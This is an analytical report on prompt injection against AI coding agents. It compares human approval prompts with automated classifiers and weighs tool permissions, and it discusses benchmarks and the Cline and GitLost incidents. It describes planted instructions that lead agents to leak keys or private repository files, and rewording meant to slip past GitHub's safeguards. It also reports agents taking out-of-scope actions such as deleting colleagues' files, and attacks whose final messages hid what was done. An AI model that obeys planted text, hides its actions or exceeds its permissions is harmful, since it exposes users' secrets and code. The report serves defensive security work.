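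The third condition is easy to overlook because any web request can carry data out, even one that only loads an image. When researchers have reported thefts, software vendors have usually fixed them by blocking these routes. OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing requests. In a June 2026 entry, Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026) praises it for relying on fixed rules, which an attacker can't get around by persuasion. OpenAI warns that an injection could still affect how ChatGPT behaves or make its answers less accurate.

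The trifecta is a good test for theft, but it misses sabotage. Hardy's compiler destroyed the billing records without revealing a secret or sending data anywhere. Siu and colleagues also list deleted production data and redirected payments among the harms an attacker might cause. Sabotage is possible if an agent reads untrusted content and can change something that matters. Most coding agents meet the second condition because their job is to change code. An agent with no secrets and no network connection could still introduce a flaw into a program, which the developer might later publish as usual. Cutting off the network therefore protects the user of a coding agent much less than the user of an agent that only reads and summarises.

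### Can training solve the problem?

If developers could train models well enough, it might not matter that models can be confused in principle. The best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs, an outside company, prepared 72 scenarios with planted instructions and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Even without auto mode's safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. This second result is better evidence about training because it excludes the effect of those safeguards.

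As in the Gray Swan competition, general ability alone doesn't seem to protect models from attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, found that greater capability didn't by itself make models more resistant.

A result of zero successes in 720 attempts is also consistent with a small true success rate. If the attempts were independent, the result would rule out a rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But ten runs of one scenario aren't really independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Later in August, Willison (2026) relayed a report from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said his attack on auto mode worked 80% of the time. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk.

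Ye and colleagues offer a reason why good scores may not carry over to new attacks. A model can resist a planted instruction because it detects that the text didn't come from the user, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. They think current models mostly rely on the second method, which fails when an attack looks unfamiliar.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read messages but gave it no permission to send any. Ordinary emails that claimed it had permission got it to send a message in 0.67% of cases. An attacking model that could revise its emails after each failure succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, with up to 45 attempts at each. In most of these cases, the assistant accepted a false claim that the user had approved the action. The attacking model could read the assistant's general instructions and practise on it, which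 real attackers usually can't do. However, the best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases without changes.

Training can't fix some of these mistakes because the model lacks the information it would need to avoid them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If everything the agent can observe is identical whether the statement is true or false, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both cases. It then wrongly refuses a genuine request with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly pays a false one with probability *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Training the agent to be more cautious or more helpful can reduce one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the agent needs more information, for example from the head of department.

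This proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it applies only when a harmful request and a legitimate one look identical to the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show how often this happens. Many attacks on coding agents probably don't look identical to any legitimate request. A reviewer has no good reason to publish a project's passwords, whoever asks, so training could in principle make that mistake extremely rare. False claims that a maintainer has already approved an unusual change are much harder to train against, because the same claim will sometimes be true.

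OpenAI trains its models against prompt injection and uses automated tools to search for new attacks. But in December 2025 it wrote that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025) and compared it to scams that target people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker deceives people instead of breaking into their software. Training staff to recognise scams helps, but a sensible company also limits how much money one deceived employee can send.

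Training also doesn't change the agent's ambient authority. Even a model that correctly identified the author of every sentence couldn't make a GitHub request with only the stranger's permissions, because its only token is the project's. It could refuse to act, but if it did act, it would act with all of the token's permissions.

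## What is lost when people stop approving each action?

GitHub can't detect whose instruction prompted an agent's request, but a person who sees the request first may be able to, because they know what they asked the agent to do. Removing the approval step could remove a valuable safeguard, or it could change almost nothing if the person was clicking "approve" without reading.

### Five kinds of checkpoint

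A checkpoint is a point at which a person must approve before an action takes effect. Five kinds are common.

| Checkpoint | What the person sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an answer by hand | The whole answer | Bad advice that looks sound |
| Approving a command | Usually the command, on one line | Effects that the command doesn't reveal |
| Approving a plan | A description of the intended work | What the agent did while planning, and later departures from the plan |
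| Approving a run before it starts | The task and the agent's permissions | Everything the agent then reads and does |
| Reviewing changes before merging | The finished changes to the code | Theft, deletions and messages during the run |

Copying an answer and approving a command both give the user a chance to prevent harm, but an approval prompt often leaves out information the user needs to judge the command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a bare command, which tells the user less than a preview of a file edit or a written plan would. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or misusing files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let everything run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what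 the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine even if a stranger has changed the script, because the prompt doesn't show the code that will run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

A plan is easier to understand, but the user sees it only after the agent has started working. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent reads files and runs commands to explore the project before it presents a plan. The agent normally can't edit the source code during this stage, but an instruction planted in one of those files can influence both the exploration and the plan. The first option on the approval screen also starts the work in auto mode, so a user who chooses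 it approves most of the agent's later actions along with the plan.

People have the least information when they approve a run in advance. A maintainer who sets up an agent to review pull requests approves every future run before any of those pull requests exist.

GitHub puts its main checkpoint at the end. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that GitHub's coding agent can save work to a separate branch but can't push it directly to the project's default branch. Someone who reads the finished change may notice a planted flaw, but the change won't show that a password left the machine during the run. The agent's summary may not mention it either, since attacks in the Gray Swan competition usually counted only if the final message concealed them.

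Auto mode depends on this last checkpoint. It lets the agent edit most files in the project folder without calling the classifier because, as Anthropic explains, the user can review those edits later through version control. If nobody reads the changes before merging them, neither a person nor the classifier has checked them for sabotage.

### How carefully people read the prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so they probably overstate how careful people are. One interviewee said there was "no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

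People sensibly give some requests more attention than others. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This should help against an agent's accidents, but it helps less against an attacker, who can choose an action that looks routine.

Prompts can also annoy people so much that they switch them off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with the name of a common programming language, which in practice allows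 almost anything. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviews 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, finds that the only alternative to constant prompts is often an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported when it introduced auto mode, but reject 39% of plans. The high approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them. But people can reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the rate doesn't show that they would notice a plan shaped by an attacker.

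### Anthropic's approval experiment

To measure how often people miss a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. The researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt per tester with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, which gave 1,053 trials. The commands never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

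The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

For dangerous commands like these, the chance that nothing stops a harmful action (*s* in the earlier formula) was about 86% when a tester had to approve each action and 11% with auto mode. Using both, so that either could block a command, would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding these testers' approval to auto mode would have made little difference.

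Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic attributes the drop to fatigue, which is plausible, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving commands quickly from the start. Even early in a session, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so tiredness can't be the main reason for the poor result.

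The testers may have been less careful than developers usually are, because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. It's also not entirely clear how much the testers knew about programming, since the post's text describes them as professional testers, while its chart, as Willison describes it, labels them developers. With 1,053 trials, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points, so the main doubt is whether the result applies to developers doing real work.

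Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, which it announced when it made auto mode the default. In the same post, it claimed that business customers who use the mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Vorwerck (2026) adds in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Willison finds it easy to believe that auto mode works better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

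Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

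People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

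Every prompt in Yan's study described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. That may explain part of the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. The frequency of bad actions may also contribute, since Yan's participants saw seven in 18 prompts, which gave them reason to stay alert, while Anthropic's testers saw one in an entire session. Together, the studies suggest that approval can work better than it did in Anthropic's test, but a coding agent's prompts are probably more like the ones in that test.

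### How automated reviewers work

Auto mode scans what the agent reads, and it also has a classifier that can block the agent's actions before they run. In Anthropic's design, a fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

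The second stage also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's wishes, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic therefore called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who was carefully reviewing every action.

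When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, an unattended run ended at that point because there was no user to ask. In current versions, according to Anthropic, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. The user may therefore never learn that the agent repeatedly attempted things it shouldn't.

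OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, examines only actions that would go outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found another way to proceed after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

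In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent was overeager. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that involved running outside code, exposing secrets or uploading data, and 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the additional misses weren't serious, but that people and automated tools have misled Auto-review into approving commands. They don't expect such systems ever to provide firm guarantees.

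The Trajectory Labs test gives a rough idea of the benefit. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned that test, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode succeeded in 10 of 15 runs across three versions. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) later accepted a reader's correction that the attack wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, since the model never obeyed a planted instruction.

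### What the user knows and the classifier doesn't

In the most detailed independent test so far, automated reviewers did much worse than in the vendors' own tests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 routine jobs, such as cancelling tasks on a shared computer or clearing out old files. The jobs came from a benchmark that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had used to test auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Each job comes with a list of what the agent may change, so the researchers could classify every action as authorised or out of scope.

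| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three reviewers was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one, mainly because the requests were vague. In one job, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't say so. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

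When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating the limits, the three products approved between 8% and 26% of the same out-of-scope actions. They also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated all 128 jobs with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, so these rates are much higher than one would expect in ordinary work. All the out-of-scope actions also came from honest requests, so the test doesn't measure protection against planted instructions. But it does show that when users stop approving each action, their knowledge of what is off limits is lost. The user who typed the vague request probably knew not to touch a colleague's files, but a classifier has to infer this from a few sentences, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily do better. When Yang and colleagues sent the recorded actions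 to stronger models from the same companies, misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. They fell for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block.

The user's knowledge doesn't help if the approval prompt doesn't show whose file the action would affect. That information is often in the results of earlier tool calls. Claude Code withholds those results from its classifier to protect it, but this can also hide what an action will affect. In a separate comparison of nine models, with the limits stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they couldn't see earlier results and 4% when they could. Codex's reviewer sees shortened versions of those results, so it can check what a command will affect, but text written by an attacker can also reach it.

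### Many people or one classifier

Averages leave out one possible advantage of people. A classifier that millions of users share may make the same mistake for all of them, while different people may make different mistakes. Suppose that an attack reaches 20 people, and each has a 13.6% chance of noticing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices is

1 − (1 − 0.136)²⁰ ≈ 95%

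If 20 people each review a copy of the same attack, one who notices it could warn the rest. If a shared classifier that always gives the same verdict misses one copy, it misses all 20, and nobody warns the others.

This argument is about detection, and the average harm is still greater when people approve each action. About 17 of the 20 people would approve the dangerous command, whereas a classifier that stops 89% of attacks would leave about two victims on average, although most attacks might have no victims and the rest might have all 20. A warning also helps only if the person who notices the attack tells someone who can act before it has reached everyone else.

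It is a strong assumption that people notice attacks independently, because they see the same prompts in the same products, and a command that looks harmless to one developer will probably look harmless to the next. Suppose that 85% of people notice 16% of dangerous commands, and nobody notices the rest. The average person still notices 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the chance that at least one of 20 people notices a particular attack is 16%, compared with 95% if they noticed independently.

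Anthropic's figures are some evidence that people and auto mode miss the same attacks. Testers blocked 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (14.6%), but only six of the 116 that it allowed (5.2%). If their errors were unrelated, we would expect testers to have blocked about 16 of the 116. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference if the trials were independent, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so they may not have been. If each person catches 5.2% of the attacks that auto mode allows, even 20 people judging independently would have only about a 65% chance of catching any given one.

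A shared classifier isn't perfectly consistent either. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's classifier the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. An attack that gets past it once may therefore fail elsewhere. But using models from several companies wouldn't necessarily make the errors independent. The nine models in the separate comparison missed 29% to 87% of the out-of-scope actions, and most of those actions broke the same unstated rules.

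Still, attackers can subscribe to the same product and test an attack on the shared classifier before using it, which they can't do with developers they don't know. The vendor, in turn, can protect every user with one repair, which is much easier than retraining large numbers of tired developers. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode for two weeks, Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

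### Asking less often

If people pay less attention the more often an agent asks, fewer prompts could make them better reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that referring more actions to that person can make the system less safe. This result was calculated rather than observed in people, but Anthropic's figures give a similar one. Suppose the last of 100 commands is dangerous. Someone who has to approve all 100 would stop it about 5% of the time. Now suppose a filter refers only a few commands to that person, and the dangerous one is among them 90% of the time. If they block 17% of the dangerous commands they see, as testers did early in a session, they would stop it about 15% of the time.

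Yan's experiment is less encouraging. In one group, a model handled eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unwanted ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly fewer than people who had to approve every action, though a day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask me" for most of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

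Many developers have shifted their attention from approving each action to interrupting the agent and checking its results. In an Anthropic study of Claude Code use, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards. Interrupting depends on someone watching, which is unlikely when an agent works through the night. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck about starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three pull requests in the morning.

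Some users keep manual approval for the work where a mistake would do the most harm. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but told Vorwerck that he checks every tool call by hand when an agent can change production systems. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes.

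## How do tool permissions turn a planted sentence into an action?

When nobody reviews an agent's tool calls one by one, the agent's permissions largely determine how much harm a planted sentence can do. Several steps have to happen before the sentence changes anything outside the model. An assistant without tools can't carry out most of these steps, so a person has to.

### From text to effect

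Suppose an agent sorts the issues that people submit to a public project, and a stranger opens an issue that contains an instruction for the agent. The table shows the steps from that instruction appearing on the page to its effect.

| Step | Coding agent | Assistant without tools |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the text | The harness fetches it automatically | A person has to paste it in |
| The text influences the model | Possible | Also possible |
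| The model asks for an action | It produces a tool call | It can only write advice |
| Something checks the request | The harness applies rules that someone set earlier | The person decides whether to follow the advice |
| The action uses someone's credentials | The pipeline's token or the developer's account | The person's own, if they choose to act |
| Something outside changes | For example, a comment, a file or a release | Nothing, unless the person acts |

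Microsoft (2026) says that agents in automated pipelines follow much the same pattern whichever company makes them. Most agents give equal weight to every comment, issue and pull request description, according to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*.

The biggest difference between the agent and the assistant is which credentials each can reach. GitHub runs each pipeline job on a machine called a runner, which usually exists only for that job. Depending on how the project's owners set it up, the runner may hold the repository's access token, passwords for cloud services, tokens for publishing software and keys to other companies' services.

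In the earlier formula for expected loss, *s* was the chance that nothing stops an action once the model has followed a planted instruction. For an agent, it depends on the last three steps:

*s* = P(the check allows the action) × P(the credentials are sufficient) × P(the effect gets out)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. If any probability is zero, the attack fails no matter how often the model follows planted instructions. For example, an agent whose credentials don't allow it to publish a package can't publish one, even if it follows a planted instruction to try.

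Cutting off one tool's access to secrets may not cut off another's. Microsoft found such a gap in Anthropic's ready-made pipeline agent, Claude Code Action. When strangers could trigger the agent, its command tool ran inside a sandbox from which the harness had removed the passwords and keys. Its file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox, in a process that still held them. In a laboratory test, Microsoft planted an instruction that made the agent read the key to the project's Anthropic account and reveal it. Neither the model's caution about revealing keys nor GitHub's automatic scanner for leaked keys prevented this. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the files concerned six days later.

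### What each permission allows

Permissions differ in how much harm they allow and in how easily someone can undo it.

| Permission | Harm it can allow | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Reading secrets | Exposure of passwords, keys or private code | Any route out, including a public comment |
| Running commands | Damage to any file the agent can change | Credentials or a network connection on the same machine |
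| Reaching the network | Leaks of whatever the agent can read | Access to secrets |
| Writing to the repository | A hidden flaw in the project's code | A pipeline that releases changes without review |
| Publishing packages | Harmful software on other people's computers | Automatic updates |

Permission to run commands may give an agent all the other permissions in the list, because a command can read a file, contact a server or change the repository. Only the sandbox and the credentials the agent can reach limit what a command can do. An agent that can only label issues is much safer, even if its model is just as easy to fool.

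A repository's owners can undo a harmful edit once they notice it, and they can replace a leaked password but not recall it. Withdrawing a package from a public registry stops new downloads but doesn't remove it from computers where it is already installed. Permission to publish therefore has the widest reach, and can harm people who have never used an agent or heard of the project's issue tracker.

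### Why combinations matter

Reviewing each permission separately gives a poor estimate of the risk, because permissions that are fairly safe on their own can be dangerous together. Willison applies this reasoning to data theft in his "lethal trifecta".

Microsoft recommends a broader test, which it calls the Agents Rule of Two. An AI-powered pipeline should never have all three of these abilities at once:

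- it processes untrusted input;
- it can reach sensitive systems or secrets;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

This rule covers some kinds of sabotage as well as theft, but an agent that passes it isn't necessarily safe. Microsoft also describes an agent that tried to resolve every new issue opened in a copy of a major documentation project. It could search and read files and submit changes as pull requests. Someone used an issue to steer it into adding harmful code to a documentation page. The attack needed no secret, and whether the agent broke the rule depends on whether a public project's documentation counts as a sensitive system.

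A maintainer or a pipeline would still have had to merge that change before it reached readers. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy for practice, and it reports no damage. But through the agent, a stranger who couldn't write to the project directly could prepare changes to it.

### Running the tests runs the author's code

Permission to run a project's tests is broader than it sounds, because tests are programs and whoever wrote them decided what they do. They normally run with the same access as any other command the agent starts. Installing packages raises the same problem, because many include scripts that run automatically during installation.

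The harness receives a single tool call that starts the tests or the installer. Whatever the program does next involves no further tool calls for the harness to check. The security researcher Adnan Khan points out in *Clinejection* (2026) that a model which runs an installer cannot inspect what the installer executes. A rule that allows tests and installers but blocks other commands therefore protects much less than it seems to, unless a sandbox also confines the programs those commands start.

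Developers faced this problem long before they had agents. Anyone who downloads a project and runs its tests is running a stranger's code, and few people read all of it first. With a chat assistant, the person still decides whether to run the code and on which machine, but an agent may run the tests several times during one task to check its work.

### The CIPR benchmark

Zhu and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong with a benchmark called CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). They took 20 real projects in four programming languages and planted code that tried to send a secret to an outside server. They gave Codex, running on GPT-5.4, one of four ordinary tasks and let it take any action without approval.

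They worded each task in four ways and gave the agent either no extra guidance, ordinary advice on working productively, or that advice plus security rules. That makes 48 combinations, which they ran on 20 projects with two placements of the malicious code, for a total of 1,920 runs. An attack succeeded if a mock server in the test environment received the secret. A language model read the record of each run to judge whether the agent had recognised the danger.

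| Task | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% |

The agent was the same in every row, but the attack succeeded more than five times as often when the user asked for the tests as when they asked for a bug fix. Zhu and colleagues planted the malicious code in a test file for both tasks. An agent fixing a bug may run only some of the tests, so it often never runs that code. The low rate for bug fixing therefore doesn't show that the agent was more careful.

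Zhu and colleagues think that the task also changes how the agent interprets what it reads. In one project, an agent told to set up the software treated a configuration file as something to check, noticed the suspicious part and warned the user before running it. When told to run the tests, the agent treated a supporting file as part of the test infrastructure and ran it without comment. This explanation is plausible, but the malicious code was in a configuration file in the setup task and a test file in the testing task, so the type of file may explain some of the difference.

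A further breakdown, with slightly different overall rates, shows how often the agent had read the poisoned file.

| | Set up the project | Run the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the file | 86.4% | 72.3% |
| Attack succeeded | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| Attack succeeded, among runs where the agent read the file | 26.4% | 51.3% |
| Agent raised an alert | 30.9% | 8.2% |

When the task was to run the tests, the agent both read the file and leaked the secret in 0.723 × 0.513, or about 37%, of runs. Attacks succeeded in 44.7% of runs overall, so in roughly one successful attack in six, the agent had never read the malicious file. For the setup task, the share was nearly one in four. Training a model to recognise dangerous code can't directly help in those cases, because the model never saw the code.

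### Warnings that came too late

The security rules told the agent, for example, to ask before contacting the network or not to run unverified code. They made the agent warn the user more often but didn't clearly reduce the attack's success rate. The warning often came during or after the theft. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the harness block the action whenever the agent raises a warning, but this helps only when the warning comes before the theft.

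The security rules could have lowered the success rate of theft by a few percentage points without the study detecting it. Each kind of guidance had 640 runs, and the average success rate was about 23%, so each rate has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points.

The wording of the request mattered less than the task. Very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29% compared with the standard wording. Zhu and colleagues suggest two conflicting explanations. One is that the agent explored the project more thoroughly and found the malicious code. The other, from their case study, is that the agent did less work and stopped before it reached the code. In that case it made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and ran two test commands instead of six. The second explanation fits their breakdown of the results better, since vague requests didn't make the agent more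 likely to read the poisoned file.

Even this effect is uncertain. The researchers first tried 15 styles on part of the benchmark and kept the three whose results differed most from the standard wording, which tends to exaggerate differences. Requests with typing errors had a slightly higher success rate and fewer warnings, but chance could explain both.

### Other agents and the limits of the test

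Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in an open-source agent called OpenCode, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Running the tests was the most dangerous task in every case and produced the fewest warnings. Attacks succeeded most often in Codex, with both models, and least often in Claude Code. The harness seems to matter as well as the model, since attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more often in Codex than in OpenCode. Claude Code's lower rate could be due to its model or its harness, because the researchers changed both at once.

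CIPR measures only data theft, so it doesn't cover deleted files or hidden flaws in the code. It also let the agents act without approval from a person or classifier. A sandbox that blocked outgoing connections would have prevented the thefts CIPR counted, even if the agent had run every malicious file. CIPR ran each combination of task, wording, guidance, project and placement only once, and OpenAI has since released several newer models. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a restricted, up-to-date agent would leak a secret. The danger of running tests is more likely to persist, because running a test means executing the code in it.

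The benchmark also leaves out the first step, in which the agent obeys a stranger's sentence, as could happen in the Cline case. Its attacker instead planted code that the user's own request might cause the agent to run.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up Claude to sort the issues that people submitted to the project. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) and Khan's account describe a series of failed boundaries:

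1. **Access to the agent.** Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.
2. **Commands.** The agent could run commands, so a planted instruction could lead it to run a stranger's code.
3. **Separation between jobs.** The job that sorted issues shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that released a new test version every night. Code running in the first job could tamper with files that the second would use.
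4. **Publishing rights.** The nightly job held tokens that could also publish Cline's ordinary releases.
5. **Revocation.** When Cline later tried to cancel the exposed tokens, it deleted the wrong one for npm, the public registry that distributes the command-line program.

The job that sorted issues looked fairly safe on its own, because its GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change the code. The danger came from the combination of both jobs and the cache they shared, so someone reviewing only the agent's own permissions could easily have missed it.

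Khan reported the problem on 1 January and got no useful reply to several messages. Cline did not act until Khan published the findings on 9 February, when it removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline answered that it had revoked all the old tokens, but one still worked, and someone used it six days later.

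Khan had demonstrated the first part of the attack on a copy of the project. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition, carried out Khan's planted instruction in every test. The two results don't contradict each other, because Khan could choose an instruction that worked.

How the real attacker got the token is less certain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the attacker "reportedly" exploited the agent that sorted issues. Khan calls this the most obvious route and found signs of tampering in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, about a week before the findings became public. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to an issue with a planted instruction in its title. Together, these accounts make the route likely, though nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

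The damage was much smaller than the access would have allowed. The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for, and left Cline's own program unchanged. That version was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads in that time and quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs who considered the overall impact low. Cline found no evidence that anyone's data had leaked.

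Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected. The nightly job also held tokens for publishing the main extension, but Cline had successfully replaced them on 9 February. That extension has about five million installations, according to Khan, and a harmful update would have run with the full permissions of each developer who received it automatically.

The agent was only part of the problem. Shared caches, tokens with too many permissions and failed revocations also cause trouble in pipelines without AI, and Khan says none of the techniques was new. The agent gave the attacker an easy way in, whereas a fixed script that sorted issues by keyword would have processed the same title without running a stranger's code.

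### The GitLost disclosure

In the second case, the agent didn't need to run commands. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes an attack by the security company Noma on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that lets maintainers write instructions for a pipeline agent in ordinary language. The workflow Noma tested started when an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and text, and could post a comment in reply and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

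Each of these permissions has an ordinary use. An agent may need other repositories to understand a problem, and an agent that answers issues has to post comments. Together they let the agent copy text from a private repository to a public page. Noma opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a colleague, and an automatic rule assigned it. The agent then fetched an introductory file from a private repository and posted its contents where anyone could read them.

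The model treated a stranger's text as a legitimate request after Noma reworded the instruction to get around GitHub's safeguards. The permission checks then let the agent read the private file and comment on the public issue because it was entitled to do both, but nothing compared who could read the file with who could read the comment.

A chat assistant without tools might have treated the same request as genuine, but it couldn't have fetched the file. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reports that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had demonstrated a similar leak with the GitHub tool, which met all three conditions of the lethal trifecta. So the combination was already known when GitHub's own workflows made it possible again.

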